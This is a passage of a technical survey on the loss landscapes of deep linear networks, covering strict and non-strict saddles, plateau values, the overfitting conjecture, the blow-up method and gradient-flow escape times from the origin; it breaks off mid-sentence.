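In a chain of scalar weights, a saddle is strict if exactly two weights are zero and non-strict if three or more are. A weight matrix can carry some modes and not others, so in deep networks with matrix layers the classification depends on the ranks of the layers and of their products instead of the number of zeros. Achour and colleagues derived the exact rule, for any depth and any hidden-layer widths, in a 2021 preprint that was published in final form in 2024.

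### The classification

At every critical point the product $W_L\cdots W_1$ reproduces a set $S$ of $r$ modes and misses the others. Let $r_{\max}$ be the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and the output, so that the product can have rank $r_{\max}$ at most. There are three cases:

- If $S$ consists of the $r_{\max}$ strongest modes, the point is a global minimum.
- If $S$ contains a mode but misses a stronger one, the point is a strict saddle, whatever the individual layers look like.
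- If $S$ consists of the $r$ strongest modes and $r<r_{\max}$, the point is a saddle, and the ranks of certain partial products determine whether it is strict.

A saddle that misses a stronger mode has the same way out as in a two-layer network, the exchange of the weaker mode $j$ for the stronger mode $i$. At a balanced saddle the eigenvalue for this exchange is

$$\sigma_j^{(L-2)/L}\,(\sigma_j-\sigma_i),$$

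which for $L=2$ is the difference $\sigma_j-\sigma_i$ of the two-layer case.

If the network has already learned the $r$ strongest modes, no exchange helps, because no matrix of rank $r$ fits the target better. The loss can fall only if the product gains rank, which requires a new route through all the layers for a missing mode. At second order, only two layers can change at once, so the other layers must already provide the rest of the route. For a pair of layers $i>j$, the rest consists of two products, which Achour and colleagues call complementary blocks:

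$$W_{i-1}\cdots W_{j+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{j-1}\cdots W_1\,\Sigma^\top\,W_L\cdots W_{i+1}.$$

The inner block contains the layers between the pair and equals the identity if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours. The outer block contains the layers before $j$ and after $i$, joined through the target. Both blocks have rank at least $r$, because the learned modes pass through them. A new mode needs rank beyond $r$ in both blocks.

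A pair of layers is *tightened* if at least one of its blocks has rank exactly $r$. A critical point is tightened if every pair is. By the theorem, a saddle with the $r$ strongest modes is non-strict if and only if it is tightened.

Achour and colleagues prove the two directions separately. If a pair of layers is not tightened, they change only those two layers, by amounts depending on a number $\beta$. The second-order change in the loss is then $a\beta^2+c\beta$ with $a\ge0$ and $c\ne0$, which is negative for small $\beta$ of opposite sign to $c$. If the point is tightened, the first-order change in the product contributes at least $\|A_3\|^2+\|A_4\|^2$ to the second-order change in the loss, where the matrices $A_3$ and $A_4$ depend on the perturbation. Changing two layers at once contributes $-2\langle A_3,A_4\rangle$. The sum is at least $\|A_3-A_4\|^2$, so it is never negative.

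A saddle with the $r$ strongest modes is non-strict if at least three weight matrices have rank exactly $r$, which is easier to check than every pair. Any pair leaves out at least one of these three matrices, so the block containing that matrix has rank at most $r$. The condition is not necessary. One counterexample has four $3\times3$ layers, where $W_1$ and $W_4$ have only their first diagonal entry nonzero, $W_2=\operatorname{diag}(1,1,0)$ and $W_3=\operatorname{diag}(1,0,1)$. Only two of the matrices have rank 1, but the product $W_3W_2$ also has rank 1, so every pair is tightened.

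In a two-layer network, the only pair has the blocks $I$ and $\Sigma^\top$. Both have rank at least $r_{\max}$, so no saddle is tightened and all are strict. The rule also explains why gradient descent encounters no non-strict saddles in the very wide networks of Du and Hu. In those networks, the product $W_L\cdots W_2$ keeps full rank throughout training, so the first and last layers never form a tightened pair.

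Wendin and Altafini show that at a balanced critical point every layer has the same rank as the product. With three or more layers, every balanced saddle at which the network has learned the strongest modes is therefore non-strict.

### Three layers of size 2×2

Suppose a network has three $2\times2$ layers, each equal to $\operatorname{diag}(s,0)$ with $s=2^{1/3}\approx1.26$, and the target has strengths 2 and 1. The product of the layers is $\operatorname{diag}(2,0)$, so the network has learned only the stronger mode. All three layers have rank 1, and the saddle is non-strict.

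The Hessian confirms this. Let $x$ be a small weight from input 2 to the first unit of the first hidden layer, and $y$ a small weight from the first unit of the second hidden layer to output 2. Together they give mode 2 a route of strength $sxy$ through the unit that already carries mode 1. They also cause leaks, because input 2 now reaches output 1 with strength $s^2x$, and input 1 reaches output 2 with strength $s^2y$. The loss changes by

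$$\tfrac12s^4(x^2+y^2)-s\,xy,$$

with eigenvalues $s^4\pm s$, or 3.78 and 1.26. The leaks cost more than the route gains. The only other nonzero eigenvalue, 7.56, comes from rescaling the learned mode, and the remaining nine are zero.

The loss can still decrease along mode 2 through the second diagonal entries of the three layers, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. As a function of these entries, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-w_1w_2w_3)^2$. This is the loss of the three-weight chain, and the saddle is at the chain's origin, where the loss falls only at third order.

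If we replace the zero in the middle layer with a number $c>0$, so that $W_2=\operatorname{diag}(s,c)$, the product stays the same and the gradient is still zero. But the middle layer now has rank 2, and the first and last layers no longer form a tightened pair. The loss gains the term $-c\,w_1w_3$, whose Hessian has eigenvalues $c$ and $-c$, so the saddle is strict.

If the network learns the weaker mode first, with every layer equal to $\operatorname{diag}(0,1)$, all three matrices again have rank 1. The saddle is still strict, because the network has not learned the stronger mode.

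| Layers | Learned strength | Loss | Nonzero Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all zero | none | 2.5 | none | non-strict |
| all $\operatorname{diag}(0,1)$ | 1 | 2 | 3, 3, −1 | strict |
| all $\operatorname{diag}(s,0)$ | 2 | 0.5 | 7.56, 3.78, 1.26 | non-strict |
| as above, but middle layer $\operatorname{diag}(s,c)$ | 2 | 0.5 | 7.56, 3.78, 1.26, $c$, $-c$ | strict |

For saddles that miss a stronger mode, Wendin and Altafini construct a direction in which the second derivative of the loss is $-(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2)$, here $-3$. This value is the same for all saddles with the same learned modes, but the length of the direction varies, so the corresponding eigenvalue can still be close to zero, as in two-layer networks.

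They also point out that gradient flow from some starting points cannot follow such a direction. If all layers start diagonal, gradient flow keeps them diagonal, but the descent direction at $\operatorname{diag}(0,1)$ requires off-diagonal weights. For a diagonal network, this strict saddle therefore behaves like a non-strict one. If the first diagonal entry is 0.01 in every layer, the network takes about 50 units of time to learn the mode of strength 2. An off-diagonal perturbation of the same size along the descent direction grows like $e^t$ and is large after about 5 units. Diagonal networks have zero volume in weight space, but theorists often study them because their modes evolve independently.

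### How the two kinds of saddle fit together

In the example, the saddles with product $\operatorname{diag}(2,0)$ form three seven-dimensional sheets in the twelve-dimensional weight space. On each sheet, a different layer may have rank 2. On the sheet where this is the middle layer, the last layer must have a zero second row and the first layer a zero second column, which leaves two free weights in each. The middle layer has four free weights, and requiring the learned strength to equal 2 removes one dimension, so the sheet has $2 + 2 + 4 - 1 = 7$ dimensions.

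The sheets meet where all three layers have rank 1. The middle layer has only three degrees of freedom there, so this intersection, which is the set of non-strict saddles, has dimension six. Similarly, for three scalar weights, the saddles are the coordinate axes and the only non-strict one is the origin. Achour and colleagues expected non-strict saddles to be much rarer than strict ones, and here the set they form is one dimension smaller.

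At the strict saddle with $c>0$, the Hessian has seven zero eigenvalues, which equals the dimension of the sheet. The sheet is normally hyperbolic there, so the stable-manifold argument from two-layer networks applies. At the non-strict saddle, the Hessian has nine zero eigenvalues, three more than the dimension of the intersection. Higher-order terms determine the dynamics in the three extra directions, so the Hessian alone does not determine whether such saddles trap a positive volume of starting points.

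The delay changes gradually around $c=0$, even though the type of the saddle changes abruptly there. In this example, the second diagonal entries of the first and last layers start at 0.01, that of the middle layer starts at $c$, and the learned mode is exactly in place. The table gives the time until the outer-layer entries reach one half.

| $c$ | Type of the nearby saddle | Smallest eigenvalue | Time |
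|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | non-strict | 0 | 155 |
| 0.01 | strict | −0.01 | 98 |
| 0.1 | strict | −0.1 | 28 |
| 1 | strict | −1 | 4 |

A strict saddle close to the set of non-strict saddles delays training almost as much as a non-strict one. Bounding the delay therefore requires a lower limit on the size of the negative curvature.

### Plateau values and low-rank fits

At a non-strict saddle the missing modes are the weakest ones, so the loss can only be

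$$\tfrac12\big(\sigma_{r+1}^2+\dots+\sigma_{d_y}^2\big),\qquad r=0,1,\dots,r_{\max}-1 .$$

There are $r_{\max}$ such values. A network with ten modes and no layer narrower than ten has up to 1,024 critical values, but non-strict saddles occur at only ten of them. In the example above, they occur at losses of 2.5 and 0.5 but not at 2.

Achour and colleagues call these plateau values, because the training loss can stay close to one for a long time. They also show that at depth three or more, every plateau value belongs to both strict and non-strict saddles, so the loss alone does not determine which kind is nearby.

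By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation of a matrix by one of rank at most $r$ keeps its $r$ largest singular values and sets the others to zero. The product of the weight matrices at a non-strict saddle is this approximation of the target, so the loss on the plateau is the lowest that a network with a hidden layer of width $r$ could reach. A wide network on the plateau computes the same function as a fully trained network with a hidden layer of that width.

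Bah and colleagues had already shown that every non-strict saddle gives a best low-rank fit. The classification shows that the converse is false, because some strict saddles also give best low-rank fits. These results are relevant to implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions without an explicit penalty. Stopping training while it is paused at a saddle gives a low-rank fit. Achour and colleagues expect such pauses to be easier to observe near non-strict saddles, where training typically stays longer.

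### The escape experiment

The experiment in which Achour and colleagues saw five-layer networks leave strict saddles quickly but often stall near non-strict ones rests on this classification. The network had 10 inputs, 4 outputs and hidden layers of width 10. For each run, they drew 100 input–output pairs from independent standard Gaussian distributions, so the outputs had no real relation to the inputs. The saddle had learned the two strongest of the four modes. In its first and last layers, all weights to and from the eight remaining hidden units were zero. The two kinds of saddle differed only in the three middle layers:

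- **Strict:** each middle layer was the $10\times10$ identity matrix, so the eight spare units were connected all the way through.
- **Non-strict:** each middle layer had ones in the first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere.

They then added Gaussian noise to every layer, with the standard deviation set so that the noise was about 10% as large as the layer. They trained 10,000 networks from each kind of saddle, using Adam with Keras's default settings. They defined the escape epoch as the first at which the loss fell below the midpoint between its value at the saddle and its value with the third mode also learned.

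The experiment compares two extreme cases. With identity matrices in the middle, the strict saddle behaves like that of a two-layer network with eight idle units. It has $2\times8=16$ directions of negative curvature, which the middle layers do not weaken. The non-strict saddle is as flat as a five-layer network allows. A new mode must pass through five layers that all start from zero, so the loss can fall only at fifth order. Three layers of rank 2 would have been enough to make the saddle non-strict, and if the other two were the identity, the loss would fall at third order. The experiment includes neither saddles of this kind nor strict saddles with weak curvature.

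The noise also differed between the two groups because its size was proportional to the norm of each layer, which is $\sqrt{10}$ for the identity and $\sqrt2$ for the matrix with two ones. The standard deviation per weight in the middle layers was therefore 0.032 near the strict saddles and 0.014 near the non-strict ones. The smaller perturbation may explain part of the longer delay.

All runs started at the same relative distance, so the experiment does not measure how the delay grows closer to the saddle. Under gradient flow with a typical perturbation of size $\delta$, the delay grows like $\log(1/\delta)$ near the strict saddle and like $1/\delta^3$, the rate for a chain of five weights, near the non-strict one. At a relative distance of 10%, this difference is still small.

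### Ways down that the Hessian does not show

Since a non-strict saddle is not a local minimum, the loss must fall along some path that leaves it. Wendin and Altafini give a systematic way to find such paths without a Taylor expansion. Take a saddle with learned modes $S_1$ and another critical point whose learned modes $S_2$ include all of $S_1$ and some others. Let $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ be the products of the weight matrices at these points, and move the product along the straight line

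$$\Phi(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\Phi_1+\alpha\Phi_2,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

Then choose weights that multiply to $\Phi(\alpha)$ and lead from the first point to the second. There are many such choices, but all of them give the same loss:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i\notin S_2}\sigma_i^2+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\sum_{i\in S_2\setminus S_1}\sigma_i^2 .$$

This falls steadily from the first critical value to the second.

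At the non-strict saddle of the example, the path can raise the second diagonal entry $a=\alpha^{1/3}$ of every layer from 0 to 1. The loss is then $\tfrac12(1-a^3)^2=\tfrac12-a^3+\tfrac12a^6$. It decreases from the start, but its second derivative at $a=0$ is zero, so the Hessian does not show the descent.

If $k$ of $d$ modes are learned at a saddle, $2^{d-k}-1$ larger sets of modes contain them, and each gives at least one path from the saddle. At the origin of a network with ten modes, there are 1,023 such sets. This number does not depend on the width and does not replace the index, which counts the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian. For example, the origin of a two-layer network with two modes and a width of 10 has three larger sets but 20 negative eigenvalues. The construction requires $S_2$ to contain $S_1$. If the target has strengths 2 and 1, the loss along the path from the stronger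 mode alone to the weaker mode alone first falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then rises to 2.

Wendin and Altafini stress that these paths are not trajectories of gradient flow, because they connect two points where the flow is at rest, and that the relation between such paths and trajectories is unknown in general. In the example, however, the path between the endpoints follows the same curve as a network that starts with a small equal entry in every layer. That network spends most of its time near the saddle.

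A downward path from a saddle does not determine how many starting points of gradient descent escape it, as the saddle of $x^2+y^3$ shows. For deep linear networks, Achour and colleagues still listed the basin of the non-strict saddles and the time needed to escape them as open questions in a 2025 talk.

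## Deep matrix networks: can a saddle trap a positive share of starting points?

The saddle of $x^2+y^3$ attracts half of all nearby starting points, because the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalue to push trajectories away. Every linear network with three or more layers has saddles of this non-strict type. Nobody has shown that one of them traps a positive share of starting points, or proved in general that none does.

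### The overfitting conjecture

Chitour and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that no saddle traps a positive share of starting points. They assume that the data has full rank and distinct mode strengths, that there are at least as many inputs as outputs, and that no hidden layer is narrower than the output. Under these assumptions, they conjecture that gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point, whatever the depth. Since every trajectory converges to some critical point, this would mean that the basins of all the saddles together have zero volume.

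They named it the overfitting conjecture because at a global minimum the network computes the least-squares solution $YX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$. This solution fits the training data, including its noise, as closely as a linear map can, and may do badly on new inputs.

The conjecture has been proved for two layers, and for chains of scalar weights it follows from the exact basin. For deeper matrix networks, Chitour and colleagues proved that training avoids the saddles from some starting points. Their result assumes that the hidden layers do not get wider from input to output, and that each conserved matrix $C_j=W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}-W_jW_j^\top$ has at least as many positive eigenvalues as $W_{j+1}$ has rows. Conservation then keeps the smallest eigenvalue of every $W_{j+1}W_{j+1}^\top$ above a positive constant, so the loss decays exponentially to zero. In a chain of three weights, the condition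 is that the magnitudes increase from the first weight to the last, which is true for one random start in six.

They allowed for either a proof or a disproof in the remaining cases. Searches of preprints in December 2026 turned up neither.

### Where the stable manifold argument stops

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) applies the stable manifold argument to networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. The proof uses the strictness of the saddle only to show that the disc of trapped starting points has a lower dimension than the space, and a single unstable direction is enough for this. This step fails at a non-strict saddle, where higher-order terms determine whether a positive share of starting points is trapped. The saddle of $x^2+y^3$ does trap a positive share, but the origin of the three-weight chain attracts only four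 rays.

A non-strict saddle, which has no negative curvature, can slow training even if it traps almost no starting points. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) makes this point for networks that learn parity, meaning whether a string has an odd number of ones. Non-strict saddles can explain why a loss with no bad local minima is still hard to minimise, whereas strict saddles cannot if their negative curvature is bounded away from zero.

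### The rank-$k$ theorem

Bah and colleagues proved the strongest general result, assuming only that $XX^\top$ has full rank. For almost every starting point, gradient flow converges to a critical point whose product $W=W_L\cdots W_1$ has some rank $k$ and attains the lowest loss among all matrices of rank $k$. The rank $k$ lies between zero and the smaller of the narrowest layer's width and the number of modes with nonzero strength. The theorem does not determine how $k$ depends on the starting point.

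The proof shows that, for almost every starting point, the final loss is either the global minimum or one of the plateau values. At any other critical point, the network has learned a mode but missed a stronger one. Such a point is a strict saddle, and almost no trajectory converges to it. In the three-layer $2\times2$ network with strengths 2 and 1, the global minimum is 0 and the plateau values are 0.5 and 2.5.

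Almost every trajectory avoids all strict saddles, so by the classification of saddles it ends either at a global minimum or at a saddle where every pair of layers is tightened. The overfitting conjecture therefore holds exactly when the basins of these tightened saddles together have zero volume.

A lower rank than expected can appear in the limit even if the product never has that rank during training. Bah and colleagues give an example with one hidden unit that should learn to reproduce its input. The incoming weights are the strongest direction $u_1$ of the data, and the outgoing weights are $-u_1$. The product is then

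$$-\frac{1}{2e^{2\lambda t}-1}\,u_1u_1^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$. It has rank one at every finite time and converges to zero. This start is balanced. Balanced starts have zero volume among all starts, so the theorem does not cover them, and Bah and colleagues prove a separate version: almost every balanced start with a product of rank $k$ leads either to the best fit of rank $k$ or to a critical point of lower rank. They conjecture that the second outcome has probability zero whenever the target has at least $k$ modes, and that for unbalanced starts the overfitting conjecture holds without the extra assumptions on widths and mode strengths.

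Their experiments agree with the conjecture. They trained networks of 2, 5, 10 and 20 layers from random Gaussian weights, with up to 200 inputs, and the product converged to the best fit. From the two-layer start with opposite signs, the product first shrank almost to zero. Then, probably because of rounding errors, it left the saddle and slowly approached the best fit. These few configurations are weak evidence against a small basin, because one that held a thousandth of all starts would probably have gone unnoticed.

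### What the conservation law rules out

By the conservation law, the difference between the squared norms of any two layers stays constant under gradient flow. If a trajectory converges to a saddle at which two layers are zero, those layers must therefore have had equal norms at the start. The starting weights that satisfy this equation form a set of zero volume. So at any depth, the saddles with two or more zero layers, including the origin, trap no positive share of starting points.

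In a three-layer network, this excludes the case $k=0$ altogether. At a non-strict saddle with $k=0$, where the network has learned nothing, at least one of the two complementary blocks must be zero for every pair of layers. For the first two layers, the blocks are the identity and $\Sigma^\top W_3$, so $W_3=0$. For the first and last layers, they are $W_2$ and $\Sigma^\top$, so $W_2=0$. Since two layers are zero, the equation above applies.

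A three-layer network with a single output, or with a single unit in one of its hidden layers, can have only $k=0$ or $k=1$. Almost every starting point, balanced or not, therefore leads to a global minimum.

For the $2\times2$ example, only the plateau at a loss of 0.5 remains undecided. The matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ contain six independent numbers, and the non-strict saddles with this loss form a six-dimensional set whose values of $C_1$ and $C_2$ fill an open region. The conservation law therefore allows a positive share of starts to reach a non-strict saddle. Whether they do depends on the higher-order terms of the loss.

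### The blow-up method

In a November 2025 paper, revised on 1 January 2026, Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg developed a way to interpret these terms. They replace the saddle with a sphere of directions and study how trajectories move on it.

1. **Find the leading polynomial.** Expand the loss around the saddle $w_*$ and keep the terms of lowest degree that do not vanish. They form a homogeneous polynomial $P$ of degree $n$. At a saddle with a nonzero Hessian $n$ is 2, and at the origin of a network with $L$ layers it is $L$.
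2. **Use polar coordinates.** Write the weights as $w_*+\rho u$, where $\rho$ is the distance from the saddle and $u$ is a unit vector. Let $p$ be the restriction of $P$ to the unit sphere. Gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=-\rho^{\,n-1}\big(n\,p(u)+O(\rho)\big),\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=-\rho^{\,n-2}\big(\nabla p(u)+O(\rho)\big).$$

3. **Speed up time.** Both equations contain the factor $\rho^{\,n-2}$, which makes the motion ever slower near a saddle with $n\ge3$. Dividing by it changes the speed along each trajectory but not its path. The new equations also make sense at $\rho=0$, where the direction $u$ follows the gradient flow of $p$ on the sphere.
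4. **Examine the resting directions.** At $\rho=0$ the motion stops at the critical points $u_*$ of $p$. Near such a point, $\rho$ grows at the rate $-n\,p(u_*)$, and the direction moves away from $u_*$ wherever $p$ curves downward. If $p(u_*)$ is negative, the distance grows and the trajectory escapes. If $p(u_*)$ is zero or positive, the trajectory needs a downward curvature of $p$ to escape.

A saddle is *weakly strict* if $p$ has at least one direction of downward curvature at every critical point where $p\ge0$. Each resting direction then has an unstable direction, so the stable manifold argument applies again, now at points on the sphere.

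The saddle is *tamed* if the critical points of $p$ are isolated, which on a sphere means there are finitely many. Achour and colleagues show that if a trajectory stays close enough to the saddle, its direction must approach the set of critical points of $p$. If there are finitely many, the direction eventually stays in a small neighbourhood of one of them. For each critical point, the starting points that lead to this have zero volume, so together they also have zero volume.

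The main theorems follow from this local result. The starting points whose trajectories converge to any set of tamed, weakly strict saddles have zero volume, even if the set is infinite. If the loss is real-analytic and the set is compact and connected, the starting points whose trajectories come arbitrarily close to the set without converging to it also have zero volume.

Every strict saddle is weakly strict. At a strict saddle, $P$ is a quadratic form, and the critical points of $p$ are the unit eigenvectors of the Hessian. The function $p$ decreases from an eigenvector with a positive or zero eigenvalue towards an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue.

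The saddle of $x^2+y^3$ correctly fails the test. Its leading polynomial, $x^2$, has minima on the unit circle at $(0,\pm1)$. The value there is zero and the curvature is upward, so nothing pushes trajectories away from these directions.

### The method on three weights

For the loss $\tfrac12(xyz-1)^2$, the leading polynomial at the origin is $P=-xyz$. Its 14 critical points on the unit sphere are the six points on the coordinate axes and the eight points whose coordinates all have magnitude $1/\sqrt3$.

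| Directions | Number | Value of $p$ | Curvatures of $p$ on the sphere | Motion near the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal magnitudes, $xyz<0$ | 4 | 0.19 | −1.15, −1.15 | distance shrinks, direction turns away |
| coordinate axes | 6 | 0 | 1, −1 | distance stays the same to first order, direction turns away |
| equal magnitudes, $xyz>0$ | 4 | −0.19 | 1.15, 1.15 | distance grows, direction settles |

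The function curves downward in some direction at all ten critical points with $p\ge0$. The critical points are isolated, so the saddle is tamed and weakly strict, and its basin has zero volume.

The table also reproduces the exact basin, which consists of the four rays found from the explicit solution. A trajectory can shrink into the origin only along one of these rays, whose directions are in the first row, and any deviation from them grows. Along the axes, the distance to the origin does not change to first order because the axes consist of saddles. Trajectories leave for the four branches of minima along the four directions in the last row.

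The explicit solution gives more information about this network, but the blow-up method doesn't use the conservation law. Adding any smooth term of fourth or higher order in the weights to the loss generally removes the conserved quantities, but it leaves the polynomial $P$ unchanged, so the basin of the origin still has zero volume.

### Which saddles of linear networks the method covers

Achour and colleagues state that the origin of a linear network is weakly strict whenever $XY^\top$ is not zero. Their argument uses the fact that $P$ is linear in each layer. The diagonal second derivatives of $P$ therefore vanish, and at a critical point the sum of the curvatures of $p$ on the sphere is

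$$-L\,(L+D-2)\,p(u),$$

where $D$ is the number of weights. If $p(u)\ge0$, this sum is zero or negative, so either one of the curvatures is negative or all of them are zero.

The proof does not cover the second possibility, which occurs in networks with four or more layers. For four scalar weights $P=-wxyz$, and near the direction $(1,0,0,0)$ the function $p$ behaves like $-xyz$. Its value and all its curvatures are zero there, so the origin is not weakly strict. The same happens in any network with at least four layers in each direction where only one layer is nonzero. With three layers, the statement is correct if $XY^\top$ is square and invertible, as in the three-weight chain.

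Tameness is even more restrictive. In a network with three or more layers, every direction in which only one layer is nonzero is a critical point of $p$. If that layer has two or more weights, these directions form a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, so the critical points are not isolated. A chain of four or more scalar weights also has circles of critical points, such as the directions $(w,x,0,0)$ for four weights. Therefore, among networks with at least three layers, only the three-weight chain has a tamed origin.

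Without tameness, the direction of a trajectory can drift along a continuous family of critical points while the distance to the saddle shrinks. The direction may then not stay near any single critical point, so the argument with finitely many neighbourhoods fails. Achour and colleagues conjecture that their theorems hold without tameness.

A proof of their conjecture would not settle the overfitting conjecture. The conservation law already rules out the origin at any depth, so the open cases are mainly saddles at which the network has learned some modes. The Hessian is nonzero at these saddles because rescaling a learned mode raises the loss at second order. If it also has no negative eigenvalue, $P$ is a nonnegative quadratic form. The minimum of $p$ on the sphere is then a critical point with $p\ge0$ and no downward curvature, as for $x^2+y^3$, so no non-strict saddle with a learned mode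 is weakly strict.

The undecided plateau of the $2\times2$ example is of this type. A proof would probably have to separate the curved directions from the flat ones before blowing up the saddle.

### Networks with a one-neuron layer

If one layer has a single unit, or the network has a single output, the product has rank at most one and the dynamics become simple enough to solve in full for balanced starts. Eftekhari (2020), in *Training Linear Neural Networks*, and later Chen and colleagues assume $XX^\top$ to be proportional to the identity. They write the product as $s\,uv^\top$, with a size $s>0$ and unit vectors $u$ and $v$ for its output and input directions. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the components of $u$ and $v$ along mode $i$, and let $g=\sum_j\sigma_ja_jb_j$ measure how well the product is aligned with the target. With $XX^\top$ equal to the identity, gradient flow gives

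$$\frac{ds}{dt}=L\,s^{2-2/L}(g-s),\qquad \frac{d(a_i+b_i)}{dt}=s^{1-2/L}(\sigma_i-g)(a_i+b_i).$$

The second equation determines where each trajectory ends. The rate of change of $a_i+b_i$ has $a_i+b_i$ as a factor, so the sum keeps its sign, and it stays zero if it starts at zero. If the sums for two modes are both nonzero, the one for the stronger mode grows faster. Chen and colleagues prove that the network learns only the strongest mode for which $a_i+b_i\ne0$ at the start. If all the sums start at zero, the product shrinks to zero.

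Almost every balanced start has $a_1+b_1\ne0$ and reaches the global minimum. The starts that end at the saddle with only mode 2 learned satisfy $a_1=-b_1$ and have codimension one among the balanced starts. Those that end with only mode 3 learned also satisfy $a_2=-b_2$ and have codimension two, and so on.

With two inputs, two outputs and strengths 2 and 1, the directions are two angles, $u=(\cos\alpha,\sin\alpha)$ and $v=(\cos\beta,\sin\beta)$:

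| Starting angles | Learned strength | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| all others | 2 | 0.5 |
| $\beta=\pi-\alpha$ | 1 | 2 |
| $\beta=\pi+\alpha$ | none | 2.5 |

The two conditions coincide at $\alpha=0$ or $\pi$, where the product shrinks to zero. For every initial size $s$, each saddle attracts a curve in the square of possible angles. The loss of 0.5 is the lowest a single unit can reach.

Eftekhari had proved convergence for a smaller set of starts. Let $\gamma=\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. These starts satisfy $a_1b_1>c$ and $s>(c-\gamma)\sigma_1$ for some $c$ between $\gamma$ and 1. The alignment $a_1b_1$ with the strongest mode never decreases, and the other modes can lower $g$ by at most $\sigma_2$, so $g$ stays above $(c-\gamma)\sigma_1$. Whenever $s$ falls to this value it must grow again, so the product cannot vanish. When $\sigma_1=2$ and $\sigma_2=1$, the condition is $a_1b_1>\tfrac12$, and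 about 18% of random pairs of angles satisfy it.

His result was the first that does not depend on what Wendin and Altafini call lazy learning, in which the network starts closer to a global minimum than to a saddle and its training is almost linear. He also proved an exponential rate, but only for $\gamma$ below $1/(2L)$, which at depth 3 means that the second mode must be less than a sixth as strong as the first. More layers speed up training while the product is much larger than the target, because of the factor $L\,s^{2-2/L}$. When the target has strength 1 and the product is ten times as large, this factor is 20 for two layers and about 200 for five.

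Eftekhari left open whether unbalanced starting points avoid a zero product. For three layers, the argument from equal norms shows that almost all of them do.

Starts near the exceptional sets take longer, because the product may shrink while it turns. Let $R=|a_1-b_1|/|a_1+b_1|$, which exceeds 1 when $a_1$ and $b_1$ have opposite signs and is large near the exceptional set. The flow equations give $d\log R/dt=-2\sigma_1s^{1-2/L}$, and the turn is complete when $R=1$. The product can't shrink faster than the first flow equation allows with $g=-\sigma_1$. For $L\ge3$ and a start with $s_0\le\sigma_1$, the turn therefore takes at most

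$$\frac{R_0^{\,L-2}-1}{2(L-2)\,\sigma_1\,s_0^{\,1-2/L}} .$$

Chen and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. With $\sigma_1=2$ and $s_0=1$, a start with $R_0=1000$ takes at most about 250 units of time at depth 3 and at most 83 million at depth 5. With at least three inputs and three outputs, random directions give $R_0 > R$ with probability of order $1/R$ for large $R$. The share of starts that take longer than $T$ to turn therefore falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/(L-2)}$, which is $1/T$ for three layers and $T^{-1/3}$ for five.

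Chen and colleagues also ran gradient descent on a six-layer network with 8 inputs, 5 outputs and hidden widths of 3, 5, 10, 1 and 4. They chose initial directions for which the sums $a_i+b_i$ were zero for the strongest modes, and training got stuck for long periods.

For networks whose narrowest layer has two or more units, nobody has found quantities that play the role of the signs of $a_i+b_i$. Eftekhari suggests treating the modes one after another, since gradient flow moves at right angles to the directions it has already learned. This would require controlling the trajectory while one mode is almost learned and the next has barely started to grow, which is when it passes the undecided saddles.

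## Training that starts close to the origin

The origin, where every weight is zero, is the flattest saddle of a deep linear network. With $L$ layers, the loss around it changes only at order $L$ in the weights. Theorists often draw the weights at random, multiply them by a small number $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ go to zero, so that every run begins near this saddle. By the conservation law, almost none of these runs end at the origin. The leading terms of the loss determine how long the runs stay near it and in which direction they leave.

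### Escape directions and their speeds

Multiplying out the squared loss gives

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\|\Sigma\|_F^2-\langle\Sigma,\,W_L\cdots W_1\rangle+\tfrac12\|W_L\cdots W_1\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The middle term, $P=-\langle\Sigma,W_L\cdots W_1\rangle$, is a polynomial of degree $L$, and the last term has degree $2L$. Close to the origin only $P$ matters. In the polar coordinates of the blow-up method, with size $\rho$, unit vector $u$ and $p$ for the restriction of $P$ to the unit sphere, gradient flow on $P$ changes the size at the rate $-L\,\rho^{L-1}p(u)$, while the direction moves down the slope of $p$.

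Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, define an escape direction as a unit vector $u$ at which the gradient of $P$ is $-su$, where $s=-L\,p(u)$ is the speed. A trajectory that starts along an escape direction stays on it, and its distance $\rho$ from the origin obeys $d\rho/dt=s\rho^{L-1}$. In two-layer networks, the escape directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian at the origin with eigenvalue $-s$. In deeper networks, that Hessian is zero, and escape directions take the place of its eigenvectors.

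A chain of inequalities gives the highest speed. The inner product $\langle\Sigma,W_L\cdots W_1\rangle$ is at most $\sigma_1$ times the sum of the singular values of $W_L\cdots W_1$. That sum is at most the product of the layers' norms. On the unit sphere the squared norms add up to one, so their product is largest when all layers have norm $1/\sqrt L$. Hence $p(u)\ge-\sigma_1L^{-L/2}$, and the top speed is

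$$s^*=\frac{\sigma_1}{L^{(L-2)/2}} .$$

Equality requires every layer to have rank one. The first layer responds only to input 1, the last affects only output 1, and each layer in between passes on the single hidden direction that the previous one produced. If $\sigma_1$ is larger than all other strengths, only the hidden directions can still vary. In the chain of three weights with target 1, the fastest directions are the four with $p=-0.19$, whose speed is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$.

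Each weaker mode $i$ has escape directions of the same form with speed $\sigma_i/L^{(L-2)/2}$, but almost no trajectory settles on them. Adding a little of mode 1 to the first and last layers lowers $p$, with curvature $-(\sigma_1-\sigma_i)/L^{(L-2)/2}$, so these directions are strict saddles on the sphere.

### Waiting time and initial scale

Since $p$ is never below $-s^*/L$, no start can grow faster than $d\rho/dt=s^*\rho^{L-1}$. This also holds for the full loss, because its last term only slows growth. For $L\ge3$, reaching size $r$ from size $\rho_0$ therefore takes at least

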